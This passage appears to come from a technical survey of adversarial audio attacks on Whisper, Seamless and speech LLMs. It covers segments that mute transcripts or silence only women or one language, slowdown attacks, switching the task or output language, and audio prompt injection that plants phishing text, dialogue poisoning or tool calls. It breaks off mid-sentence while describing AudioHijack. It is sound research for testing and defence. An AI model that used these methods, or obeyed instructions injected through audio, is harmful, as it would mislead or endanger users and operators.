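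The segments also worked on recordings unlike the audiobooks. On TED talks, television programmes and volunteers' recordings, the muted share never fell below 92%. The attack was weaker on translation, as the table shows, and muted the medium model on only 10.5% of French clips. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens as the source language gets further from English. The base model fits this pattern, but the small model was muted most often on Korean and the medium model least often on French. The translation test changed both the task token and the language of the speech, so it can't show which weakened the attack.

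Raina and colleagues tested segments made for one Whisper model on another, in six pairings, and none muted any of the recordings. They trace this to the decoder's last layer, which scores each token by comparing the current state with a stored vector for that token. The vectors for ordinary words have roughly the same relative positions across Whisper models. The end token's position often varies much more, so a sound that triggers the end token in one model may not do so in another.

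This explanation is incomplete. By its measure, the English-only tiny and base models differ too much to share a muting segment, yet a segment trained on tiny, base and small together muted 98.4% of clips on tiny and 99.1% on base, though none on small. Training on tiny and base alone, which should have been easier, gave segments that worked on only one of the two. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs can therefore sometimes mute several candidates with one segment, but not reliably.

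In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) repeated the attack on the English-only tiny and small models, using TED talks. They could reduce the segment's maximum amplitude to about 0.005 and then its length to about 0.4 seconds before the attack weakened much. Such reductions are probably more limited on larger models, where Raina and colleagues found that shortening the segment lowered the attack's success more.

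Wong and Shen also tried a looser objective that rewards a high probability of the end token at any of the first few positions, which allows a few words in the transcript. On the tiny model, this muted 97.9% of recordings completely, compared with 80.4% for the original objective under the same limits. On the small model, it muted only 22.5%, compared with 94.8%, because the optimisation did not converge. Most of their results come from a single run, so the gain on the tiny model could be due to chance.

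### Muting speech LLMs

Ma and colleagues applied the same objective to two speech LLMs, replacing Whisper's task token with a written request for a transcript. They set no amplitude limit in these tests. The table shows the percentage of the LibriSpeech test clips that were muted.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
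|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| 6.4 s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.1 |

A segment of the length that mutes every Whisper model in the earlier tests mutes neither speech LLM, although it raises Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1% under greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the speech LLMs are about nine times as large as Whisper medium. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Granite-Speech is clearly harder to mute than Qwen2-Audio, and the two are about equally large. Loudness matters less than length. A 3.2-second segment still muted Qwen2-Audio on 98.3% of clips when its maximum amplitude was cut to 0.02, and on 97.2% when it was cut to 0.005.

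Granite-Speech escapes the attack more often under beam search because of how the software compares short and long outputs. Suppose the segment has raised the probability that the first token is the end token to 0.6, while the first word of the true transcript has a probability of 0.3. Each of the 19 tokens after that word, including the final end token, has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding picks the end token, so the output is empty. Beam search also keeps the transcript as a candidate. The transcript's total probability is only 0.3 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.11, because each further token multiplies it by 0.95.

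Beam search commonly offsets this disadvantage of long outputs with a length penalty, which favours them despite its name. At Granite-Speech's default setting of 1.0, beam search compares outputs by their average probability per token (the geometric mean). That average is about 0.90 for the transcript and 0.60 for the empty output, so the software returns the transcript.

Under beam search, the end token has to be almost certain, not just more likely than the alternatives. The segments for Qwen2-Audio probably make it that certain, since beam search made almost no difference there. Raina and colleagues also used beam search on Whisper, and a similar correction for length could be another reason the attack failed on long clips.

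The Qwen2-Audio segment, computed with a request for a transcript, transferred well to other requests. On four English collections, the muted share was 97% or more when Ma and colleagues asked for a French translation. When they asked for the speaker's gender, it was also about 97%, except on TED talks, where it fell to 85.2%. On speech in other languages the segment was less dependable:

| Request | English | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
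|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 100.0 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| Translate into French | 100.0 | 92.0 | 58.7 | 88.9 | 99.8 |
| Name the speaker's gender | 100.0 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 77.9 |

Muting attacks are least effective on German when the request is for a transcript or a translation, although German is closer to English than Japanese or Chinese is. As with Whisper, the distance between languages does not reliably predict where a muting attack will fail, so a tester has to measure each combination of language and request that the product supports.

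### Muting only some speakers

A selective attack adds a condition to the objective. Let f(x) be 1 if a recording has the attribute that the attacker wants to silence, such as a female speaker, and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues set the wanted output to

y* = end token if f(x) = 1; the model's normal transcript if f(x) = 0

and search for the segment a that maximises P(y* | Enc(a ⊕ x), p), where p is the written prompt. The attacker needs the labels f(x) only for the training recordings. After that, the same segment goes in front of every recording, and whether the output is empty depends on how the model processes the speaker's voice.

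The table shows the results on Qwen2-Audio. The last column gives the word error rate for the group the attacker meant to spare, first without the attack and then with the attack segment that has no amplitude limit. For Chinese, this is the character error rate.

| Target group | Spared group | Target muted, no amplitude limit | Target muted, limit 0.02 | Error rate of spared group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
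| Women | Men | 92.2% | 85.4% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 68.4% | 4.5% → 6.6% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 21.6% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 32.5% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 63.7% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

The segment meant to mute women also muted 14.7% of the men's clips, which accounts for most of the rise in the men's error rate. The segment meant to mute Chinese muted no English clips but almost tripled English errors, which a count of empty outputs alone would miss. The amplitude limit hardly affected general muting, but it makes selective muting much less effective. A quiet segment meant to mute English fails on about four clips in five, so the strongest language results depend on a sound that listeners may well notice.

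Ma and colleagues found that, under the segment meant to silence women, Qwen2-Audio tended to produce longer outputs when it was more confident that the speaker was male. The attack thus seems to use a distinction the model already makes. When prompted for the speaker's gender, Qwen2-Audio identifies it correctly for 92.7% of these clips. The segment works as intended on 92.2% of women's clips and 85.3% of men's, or about 89% on average. The mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a man whose voice the model classifies as female risks losing his transcript too.

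The attack is hard to find with an ordinary fairness audit. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and creates a disparity only when the segment is present, so an auditor who compares error rates for men and women on clean recordings sees none. But the attacker has to get the segment in front of everyone's speech, which requires control over something all the recordings share, such as the tone that opens each call. An outsider has no such control over a service where people upload their own files.

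In content moderation, the attacker posts the recording and can put anything in front of it, but they need a segment that works on the platform's model. The lack of transfer between Whisper models gives some protection to a platform that keeps its model secret. A platform known to use Whisper has much less protection, since an attacker can compute a segment for each model size in a few hours. Checking for empty output would catch complete muting, but a shortened transcript looks normal. On the long clips where the attack failed to mute Whisper medium completely, 25 of 43 words remained on average, and the missing 18 could include the words that break the platform's rules.

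### Output that does not stop

The decoder runs once for every token it writes, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the output, as the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains. Haque and colleagues were the first to use this against speech recognition. Their attack, SlothSpeech, perturbs a single recording to lower the likelihood of the end token at every position. At the last position, where the end token had been the most likely choice, it also raises the likelihood of the second most likely token so that the output continues. Such an attack cannot lengthen decoding in recognisers that always produce a fixed number of tokens and then discard the surplus.

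The 40-fold slowdown that Haque and colleagues report comes from Speech2Text, an older recogniser. Nearly every attacked recording made it write up to the limit of 1,001 tokens. Whisper was much more robust. On average, its output was 70% to 87% longer and its response times were 60% to 69% longer. Rare cases were worse. In one collection, the slowest response took 6.0 seconds for an attacked recording and 0.8 seconds for a clean one.

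Prolonging an output is harder than muting in one respect, because the attack has to succeed at every step and not just the first. If the software draws tokens according to their probabilities and the end token keeps a 1% chance at each step, only about one output in 30,000 will reach 1,024 tokens. Cheng and colleagues, who attacked speech LLMs that answer in speech, therefore give more weight to the end token at later steps. They also include the expected length of the output in their objective:

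E[L] = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₜ₋₁)

Here pₜ is the probability of the end token at step t, given that the output has not already ended. Each term multiplies a possible length t by the probability that the output stops exactly there. The expected length changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can increase it in small steps, whereas the actual length jumps between whole numbers and so gives no gradient.

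Of two more terms, one raises the scores of the likeliest tokens at each step, and the other preserves the meaning of the speech by keeping the encoder's representation of the attacked audio close to that of the original. When Cheng and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, only the weighted end-token term proved essential, as the success rate fell from 84% to 12% without it. Removing the meaning-preserving term barely changed the success rate, but a language model's rating of the answers fell from 4.75 to 3.92 out of 5. That term helps hide the attack by keeping the answer's wording close to normal, although a listener could still notice the long silences between fragments of speech.

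The attack worked about as well on larger models as on LFM2.5-Audio. Average output grew from 214 tokens to 920 on Fun-Audio-Chat, which has eight billion weights, and from 187 to 913 on Qwen2-Audio. Cheng and colleagues capped output at 1,024 tokens because they had limited computing resources. A service with a higher cap might lose more time, but their results don't show how long the output would continue. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks with the same aim on models that take images or video, so the weakness is not specific to sound.

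The computing needed to make each recording reduces the threat. Cheng and colleagues optimise each recording separately for up to 200 steps, each of which requires a run of the model and a gradient computation. Making one recording can therefore take far more computing than the operator wastes by processing it once. To waste more computing than they use, the attacker must submit the same file many times, which a service can detect. The perturbation is also fragile. Its maximum amplitude is 0.0001, one two-hundredth of the limit for Raina and colleagues' muting segment, and MP3 compression or random noise of similar strength weakens the attack.

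## Switching the task or the output language

A muting attack has a single target, the end token, which is the same for every recording. Task override needs a different target each time, because the right translation depends on what the speaker said. Raina and Gales, who present their attack as the first of its kind, take these targets from Whisper itself. They run each training recording through the model in translation mode and keep the output. Then they search for a universal segment a that makes the same output likely in transcription mode:

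maximise ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | a ⊕ xⱼ, T = transcribe), subject to |aᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

Here yⱼ is Whisper's output for recording xⱼ when the task token is set to translation and there is no attack, so the attacker needs neither human translations nor any knowledge of the speaker's language. But the segment can't add an ability the model lacks, and smaller Whisper models translate poorly, so Raina and Gales attacked only the medium model.

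### Making Whisper translate

The recordings came from FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages. Raina and Gales computed segments of three strengths on the French training recordings and tested them on separate French recordings. All scores in the table compare the output with human English translations.

| Task token | Segment | Maximum amplitude | Probability of English | BLEU | COMET | Word error rate |
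|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | none | – | 0% | 0.42 | 14.9 | 115% |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.63 | 16.5 | 91.5% |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 | 32.9 | 79.4% |
| Transcribe | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 | 47.4 | 57.6% |
| Translate | none | – | 100% | 17.4 | 51.0 | 55.3% |

The strongest segment almost always overrides the task token, but it's eight times as long as the others and has effectively no amplitude limit. Length and loudness changed together, so the results don't show which mattered more. Saving the segment as an ordinary sound file would also cut off any sample values beyond 1, so testers should measure success on the saved file rather than on the optimisation's raw output.

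The weakest segment switched the task on fewer than half of the recordings. A segment with the same length and amplitude limit muted this model on 97.8% of English clips. Switching the task thus seems harder than muting the model, although the two tests used different speech.

The attack either works completely or fails on each recording, and the BLEU scores also reflect this. Raina and Gales sorted the outputs by their probability of being English and computed BLEU separately above and below a moving threshold. BLEU jumped once the threshold passed 43% of the recordings for the weakest segment, 62% for the middle one and 98% for the strongest. These percentages almost exactly match the average probabilities in the table.

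The middle case can be checked by hand. If 62.4% of the recordings get a normal translation and the other 37.6% a normal French transcript, the expected BLEU is

0.624 × 17.4 + 0.376 × 0.42 ≈ 11.0

and that is the measured score. The match is a little lucky, because BLEU pools word sequences over the whole test set and isn't strictly an average of scores for single recordings. Word error rate comes closer to being one, and the same calculation gives 77.7% where Raina and Gales measured 79.4%.

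"All or nothing" describes the language of the output better than its quality. The calculation predicts COMET scores of 37.4 for the middle segment and 30.4 for the weakest, but the measured scores are 32.9 and 16.5. Either some outputs under these segments are worse than any of Whisper's normal output, or the recordings that switched are ones Whisper translates badly anyway.

The quality problem is more obvious in other languages. Raina and Gales repeated the strongest attack on German, Russian and Korean, using training recordings in each language. The last column of the table shows the number of words in the attacked output that are not in Whisper's normal translation, per 100 words of the normal translation.

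| Speech | Probability of English | BLEU, normal translation | BLEU, attack | COMET, normal translation | COMET, attack | Words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2% | 17.4 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 6.7 |
| German | 95.5% | 18.9 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| Russian | 95.4% | 14.6 | 10.4 | 40.6 | 16.8 | 32.7 |
| Korean | 98.1% | 9.7 | 8.5 | 34.9 | 18.4 | 31.7 |

All four attacks are equally successful by the language detector's measure, but by COMET the German, Russian and Korean translations lose about half their quality or more. One cause is text that has no basis in the speech. In 167 of the Russian recordings, the attacked output opened with the phrase "however, it is clear that", which opened only one of Whisper's normal translations. Raina and Gales think the segment has acquired a meaning of its own, so Whisper writes words for it before translating the speaker.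 In muting, the optimisation finds a sound for the end token. Here it seems to have also found one for a stock phrase, probably because an English opening makes an English continuation more likely. The same opening words on unrelated recordings would be a useful warning sign for an operator.

### Making a speech LLM transcribe

Ma and colleagues switched the task in the opposite direction, from translation to transcription. They gave Qwen2-Audio a written instruction to translate English audiobooks into French, and computed a 3.2-second audio segment that makes the model write an English transcript instead. Computing the segment took about 31 hours on one A100. They also compared two sources of target outputs. They trained one segment on the transcripts Qwen2-Audio writes when asked for them, as in the Whisper attack, and another on the human reference transcripts that come with the recordings.

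Word error rate is a sensible measure of success here, because the substitute task is transcription:

| Written request | Targets used to compute the segment | Word error rate against English transcript | Probability of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | no attack | 5.2% | 96.8% |
| Translate into French | no attack | 89.2% | 17.5% |
| Translate into French | model's own transcripts | 6.3% | 96.0% |
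| Translate into French | reference transcripts | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| Translate into Chinese | no attack | 66.4% | 32.0% |
| Translate into Chinese | model's own transcripts | 6.4% | 96.0% |
| Translate into Chinese | reference transcripts | 7.1% | 96.2% |

Qwen2-Audio's transcripts under attack are almost as accurate as those it writes on request. The detector averages only 96.8% even on the requested transcripts, so 96% is close to the highest possible score. The attack works just as well on the request for Chinese, which was not used in the optimisation.

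The segment works even when it is quiet. With a maximum amplitude of 0.02, the word error rate was 7.9% for the French request and 7.6% for the Chinese one. Ma and colleagues label this quiet segment as one computed from the model's own transcripts, but the results they print beside it for no amplitude limit match those of the segment computed from reference transcripts, so it's unclear which of the two they made quieter. Either way, the limit raises the word error rate by less than two percentage points.

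The Whisper segment with the same amplitude limit switched only about 43% of recordings. The quiet segment for Qwen2-Audio is five times as long, which may account for much of the difference. The direction of the switch may matter too. Without any attack, Qwen2-Audio writes English for roughly one French request in six, so the segment strengthens a mistake the model already makes. Whisper in transcription mode never wrote English for French speech.

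Tests on English speech can't show whether the segment switches the model's task to transcription or only makes it answer in English, because both would produce the same text. Ma and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they also asked for the speaker's gender, with the answer in English, French or Chinese.

| Answer requested in | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, own-transcript segment | Accuracy, reference segment | English, no attack | English, own-transcript segment | English, reference segment |
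|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| French | 91.7% | 91.5% | 55.6% | 17.8% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Chinese | 92.7% | 89.7% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 57.6% | 62.0% |

With the segment computed from its own transcripts, Qwen2-Audio still identifies the speaker's gender about as well as before, but it usually switches to English. The segment computed from reference transcripts often overrides the task entirely, so the model writes a transcript instead of answering the question.

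Ma and colleagues explain the difference by overfitting to the training task. The model's own transcripts are already in its usual style, so a segment needs little influence to elicit them. Reference transcripts follow different conventions, so a segment that forces the model to copy them has to interfere more with the model's other behavior. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one segment of each kind for one model. The two segments looked nearly identical on the translation requests alone, so a test of task override should include at least one request for which the substitute task and the substitute language give visibly different outputs.

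### Why the source language is within reach

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, measured how close a translation model is to repeating the speaker's own words. They studied Meta's 2.3-billion-parameter Seamless M4T v2 Large and a related model, Seamless Expressive. The operator of a Seamless model sets the output language with a token. If that language is the one being spoken, the model transcribes, so switching the output language to the speaker's also switches the task from translation to transcription. In what Wu and colleagues call an untranslation attack, a listener who needs German gets an accurate English transcript of English speech.

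They compared logits, the raw scores that the decoder turns into probabilities. For English speech and a French language token, the best French first token had an average logit of 15.05. The English token that the model would have chosen when transcribing averaged 7.35, and the whole vocabulary averaged 1.09. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits. Taking these averages as one typical case, the French token is e^7.7, or about 2,200, times as probable as the English one, which is why untranslated output is rare in normal use. But an attacker has to close a gap of only 7.7 to get the English token, compared with about 14 for an arbitrary token.

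Wu and colleagues suspect this closeness comes from training one model on both transcription and translation, and from translated texts that keep some foreign words, but they didn't test either cause.

Their main attack computes a separate perturbation for each recording. It compares complete probability distributions for the first five output tokens and doesn't ask for particular words:

L = Σₜ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

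Pₜ is the distribution over the whole vocabulary at step t for the attacked recording, with the language token set to German, for example. Qₜ is the distribution for the clean recording with the token set to English. The sum is zero when the model treats the attacked recording as a transcription task. A second term lowers the attention weight of the language token, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the decoder draws on that token when choosing the next one. Together, these refinements raised the average success rate only from 90.8% to 93.5%, so most of the success comes from targeting an output the model was already close to producing.

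In tests of English-to-German translation on 200 recordings from each of six collections, the attack succeeded on average in 93.3% of cases on the larger model and 95.8% on Seamless Expressive. An attack counted as successful only if the output was entirely in the source language. On TED talks, BLEU fell from 24.2 to 5.1 and from 39.2 to 5.4, respectively. Across 12 pairings of English, German, French and Spanish, success ranged from 72.5% to 86%. It was lowest for Spanish speech. The model transcribes Spanish less accurately, and the attack takes its targets from those transcripts.

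Steering only the first token still gave an average success rate of 88.5%. This helps explain the all-or-nothing response in Whisper. Training texts seldom switch languages partway through, so after one or two words the decoder continues in the language it has started in. Names are the exception. Wu and colleagues show a failure in which the model kept "Tom and Jerry" in English and then went on in French, because the name fits either language.

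An older kind of attack aims for any wrong translation. In a manual check of the outputs, it caused the loss of important information in only 28% of cases, while the untranslation attack succeeded in 85%. However, the older attack stopped as soon as the first token changed, so a more persistent version might have done more damage. The older attack took 0.66 minutes per recording, compared with 2.7 for the untranslation attack.

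Wu and colleagues report 87.5% success with a perturbation budget of 0.001, but the budget limits only how far the perturbation may move from its starting point, a piece of background music with an amplitude of 0.1. Listeners therefore hear speech with music under it. In a test with 30 people, the attacked recordings scored 3.18 out of 5 for sound quality and the originals 3.62. These ratings don't establish how many participants would have suspected an attack.

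To attack live speech, Wu and colleagues needed a universal perturbation, one that works on any speech. All their attempts to find one that could overlap the speech failed, but a one-second segment placed after the speech worked. Seamless encodes the whole recording before it produces any output, so a sound at the end can still affect the beginning of the translation. A system that translates while the person is still talking would presumably have produced most of its output before the segment arrived.

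| Recordings used to compute the segment | Common Voice 16.1 | Common Voice 17.0 | TIMIT | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 16.1 | 71.2% | 70.4% | 77.0% | 73.4% |
| Common Voice 17.0 | 75.4% | 77.4% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| TIMIT | 15.0% | 15.0% | 77.8% | 69.2% |
| TED talks | 6.4% | 4.6% | 12.8% | 79.4% |
| All four | 75.8% | 73.4% | 89.6% | 77.8% |

Common Voice contains volunteers' recordings of very uneven quality, while TIMIT is clean studio speech. A segment computed on varied recordings works on nearly all collections, but one computed on TED talks works mainly on TED talks. Testing on a single collection could therefore make a universal attack look far more or far less dangerous than it is. Success also rose with the segment's length, from 17% at half a second to 63% at three quarters of a second. When a phone one metre away played the segment at 70 decibels, about ten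 decibels louder than the speaker, it succeeded in 40% of trials. It succeeded in 10% at the speaker's own level and never at 50 decibels.

### Fooling the language detector

An attacker can also interfere one step earlier, when the model identifies the language. Multilingual Whisper models need a language token before they start, and if the operator doesn't supply one, the model predicts it from the audio. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) attacked this prediction soon after Whisper's release. Choosing a language from a list is much simpler than writing a whole sentence, so a very faint perturbation is enough to change the result. The one used in the paper was 45 decibels below the speech, or about one thirty-thousandth of its power.

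Adversarial perturbations made Whisper medium detect English, Tagalog or Serbian in 100 recordings from each of seven languages. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which were scarce in Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, it could reach 75% or more. English and Italian were less affected, but their error rates still rose by 16 to 60 percentage points, except when English was also the target, which left the error rate unchanged. A universal 30-second perturbation, computed from only 70 sentences, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language.

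For the languages with little training data, the outputs under attack were mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and the false language, unlike the clean switches in the Whisper and Seamless attacks. The difference probably arises because Whisper was trained both to transcribe and to translate French, but rarely or never on Armenian speech labelled as Serbian. An attack on the language detector therefore spoils the transcript but gives the attacker little control over what replaces it.

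The weakness is also easier to avoid when the speaker's language is known. A court with an Armenian-speaking witness can set the language token by hand, which removes the detection step that the attack targets, although the perturbation still reaches the decoder. A video platform that accepts uploads in any language can't do this.

### Choosing what the translation says

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the speaker's meaning, which the attacks described so far either leave more or less intact or destroy. With white-box access to several Seamless models and to NVIDIA's Canary, they made the translation express a sentence they had chosen, which in their tests was a short insult or rebuke. The task and the output language stay as the operator set them, so a language detector or a check for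 empty output would not detect the attack. Chen and colleagues later injected text into speech LLMs, where it can also start a tool call.

An attacker who tampers with a video doesn't know which language each viewer will choose for the subtitles. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the error over several output languages and search for one perturbation that lowers the total:

L(δ) = Σₗ Σₘ −log P(tₗ,ₘ | x + δ, language l, earlier tokens)

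Here tₗ,ₘ is token m of the attacker's sentence in language l. With English as the only target language, the perturbation produced the intended meaning in 52 of 60 trials in English, but in only 14 in Italian and 22 in Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added Mandarin, German and French as targets, it succeeded in 58 trials in English, 53 in Italian and 55 in Spanish, although the optimisation never used Italian or Spanish. They conclude that the additional languages move the perturbation closer to the meaning that all the versions share.

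These success counts depend on how similar an output must be to the target to count as a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write six paraphrases of each target and used the lowest similarity score among them as the threshold. With the English-only perturbation, the German and Italian outputs had nearly the same average similarity to the target (0.30 and 0.31), yet 27 German outputs passed the threshold and only 14 Italian ones did.

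The perturbations are also audible. At the amplitude used in these tests, 0.1, they scored only about 1.4 on PESQ. At a tenth of that amplitude, PESQ rose to about 2.4, but success in English fell to 32 of 60. An untranslation attack needs much less distortion to succeed, as one would expect if the speaker's own words are closer to the model's normal output than an arbitrary sentence is.

Liu and colleagues avoid the trade-off between an attack's strength and its quietness by using music instead of speech. They noticed that Seamless produces sentences when given instrumental music, so they adjusted the inputs of a music generator until its music led to the sentence they wanted. The music does not have to stay close to an original recording, so it can be as loud as any other music. They computed it for four languages, and it succeeded in nine or ten out of ten trials in each of six languages.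 When they played it through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, it succeeded in about half of the trials, from 25 to 47 out of 60 depending on the model, the recording device and the language. Each set of 60 trials used only six pieces of music, played repeatedly, so the result is weak evidence of how often a new piece would work.

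## Injecting answers, instructions and tool calls

Suppose a user uploads a meeting recording and asks an assistant for a summary, but another participant altered the file before supplying it. This person can't see or change the user's request, but wants the assistant to show the user a phishing link or email the user's calendar to a stranger. A targeted attack like the one on speech translation could produce the link. A speech LLM may also send the email, because once the attacker's instruction appears in the reply, it influences every later token, and some of those tokens may form a tool call.

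### Three routes from the sound to the reply

The simplest method is to mix a spoken instruction into the recording. This requires no knowledge of the model, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and anyone who plays the recording can hear it. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried it on PandaGPT, an early open model that accepts text, images and audio, and it failed. Being audible matters less when nobody listens to the recording, as with the self-hosted agents Chen and colleagues describe, which automatically fetch audio from web pages and messages. Such an agent could process a spoken command before its owner knows the file exists.

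An attacker could also try to make the recording's features imitate a written instruction w. The altered recording x̂ would then have to minimise

‖Enc(x̂) − Emb(w)‖

where Enc(x̂) stands for the audio vectors that reach the language model and Emb(w) for the embeddings of the instruction. If the two matched, the model would in effect read the instruction as text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give three reasons why this didn't work for them. The audio encoder and the text embeddings come from different models that nobody trained to produce similar vectors, so there may be no sound whose features come close to the instruction. This mismatch is known as the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also squeezes the whole recording into one vector, the size of a single text token, which leaves no room for a sentence. And a perfect match would erase the meeting from the features, so the assistant could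 no longer summarise it.

The lack of room is specific to models like PandaGPT. Voxtral's adapter outputs 12.5 vectors per second, so a few seconds of audio would provide enough positions for a short instruction. The other two objections still apply, and Chen and colleagues also reject this approach because of the modality gap.

The successful attack targets the model's output rather than its features. The attacker chooses text to appear in the reply and optimises the recording until the model produces it, as Carlini and Wagner did with transcripts. The model doesn't have to understand spoken commands, because it receives the instruction as text it has generated.

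### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and colleagues searched for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise Σ_c −log P(r | x + δ, c)

where r is the attacker's text and c runs over a set of requests that a user might plausibly make about the recording. With this method they demonstrated two attacks on PandaGPT's audio input. In a targeted-output attack the model's first reply is the attacker's text, in their example a phishing message. In dialogue poisoning the first reply contains an instruction, which takes effect later.

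Poisoning works because a chatbot keeps the conversation and feeds it back to the model with each new request:

y₂ = M(c₁, x̂, y₁, c₂)

M is the model, c₁ and c₂ are the user's first and second requests, and y₁ and y₂ are the replies. The attacker uses the recording to put an instruction in y₁, which stays in the context when the user asks something else. For example, PandaGPT kept bringing Italy into its answers after processing an altered sound. Once y₁ is written, how long the effect lasts depends on the model's memory of the conversation and its ability to follow instructions, not on the perturbation.

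The injected instruction has to look like one the model should obey. The attacker can forge a marker in the model's reply that opens the user's turn, but software may filter such markers out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead made the model state, apparently of its own accord, that it would follow the instruction. They concede that this attack is not stealthy, because the user sees the statement. However, the perturbation preserved enough of the original image or sound for the model to keep answering questions about it.

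They present all this as a proof of concept, with individual conversations rather than success rates and no limit on the size of the perturbation. But the examples show that cutting an assistant off from the internet doesn't protect it from third parties, because the user can upload a file containing the attack.

### How well plainly spoken instructions work

Speech LLMs have since learned to act on spoken requests, so audible attacks may now work. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tests them on five models. In one task, a synthetic voice reads a sentence from an academic abstract, and the user types a question about it. The attacker adds a second voice that asks a different question, and succeeds if the model answers that one.

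In another task, the user asks the model to rate the sound quality of a recording from 1 to 5. The attacker adds a sentence which claims that this voice sets the standard for the top score. Hou and colleagues measure how far this moves the average score of bad recordings towards that of good ones. Written as the strength of the attack, their measure is

pull = |μ_attacked − μ_bad| / |μ_good − μ_bad| × (1 − p)

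where each μ is an average score and p is the p-value of a significance test, so an uncertain shift counts for less. The table converts their robustness figures, measured without any defensive prompt, into success rates for the attacker.

| Model | Answered the injected question | Pull on quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 97% | 67% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 69% |
| SALMONN | 52% | 1% |
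| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 8% | 96% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6% | 19% |

Qwen-Omni-Turbo almost always ignored the injected question, but a single false claim raised its scores for bad recordings nearly to the level of good ones. Testing with questions alone would have made it look robust. SALMONN's near-immunity on quality scores also needs checking, because a model that gives every recording the same score has a pull of zero whatever the attacker does, even if it isn't resisting the attack.

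Hou and colleagues report that models that follow written instructions better tend to be easier to attack in this way, most clearly with injected questions. The trend is based on five models. Their text and table are also inconsistent in places about which model did best, for example on a task that scores emotions, but they match on the injected questions.

Liu and colleagues tested two of these models with commands played while the user is talking, and got the opposite order. Averaged over ten ways of disguising the command, GPT-4o-audio followed it in 50% of trials and Qwen-Omni-Turbo in 56%. Differences between the tests could explain this. In Liu and colleagues' test, the user speaks instead of typing, so the attacker's voice has to compete with another voice, and the attacker injects a command to use a tool instead of a harmless question. Success also depends heavily on how the command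 is disguised, with averages over all 11 models ranging from 6% to 82%. A success rate for "spoken injection" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the user was doing at the time.

The commands over live speech also disrupted the users' own requests. The 11 models completed 76% of these requests without an attack and 25% under attack, so many victims would at least have noticed that something had gone wrong.

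In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hid instructions to call a tool in documents such as emails. They gave each document to two audio models, once as text and once read aloud by a synthetic voice. GPT-Audio Mini called the attacker's tool in 27.3% of trials with text and 1.3% with speech, which would be 107 and 5 of the 392 combinations of document, goal and wording. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. The true gap for that model is probably wider, because the service blocked the text version of one of the seven wordings before it reached the model. Both models could still answer more than 90% of questions about the spoken documents, so they had processed the content but mostly didn't follow the hidden instructions.

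*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap with misleading content. On questions about what a video shows, planted content misled Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 59% of cases when it was typed and 24% when it was spoken. On questions about what can be heard, the rates were 72% and 35%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with text and present other inputs as material to describe. When they fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions shown as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They did not repeat this test with speech. If the result were the same, the gap would be smaller in models such as Voxtral, whose developers train them on spoken requests. For now, an attacker who wants to reach a given model reliably, and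 without the user hearing a command, has to optimise the sound.

### AudioHijack: what each part is for

Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack extends Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work on the output route. It requires white-box access to the model but no knowledge of the user's request, and it has to solve three problems.

In speech LLMs that use discrete tokens, rounding to the nearest codebook entry blocks the gradient. A common workaround treats the rounding step as if it did nothing and passes the gradient straight through. That isn't possible here, because the encoder's vectors and the language model's embeddings have different sizes. AudioHijack instead gives every codebook entry k a weight at each moment t:

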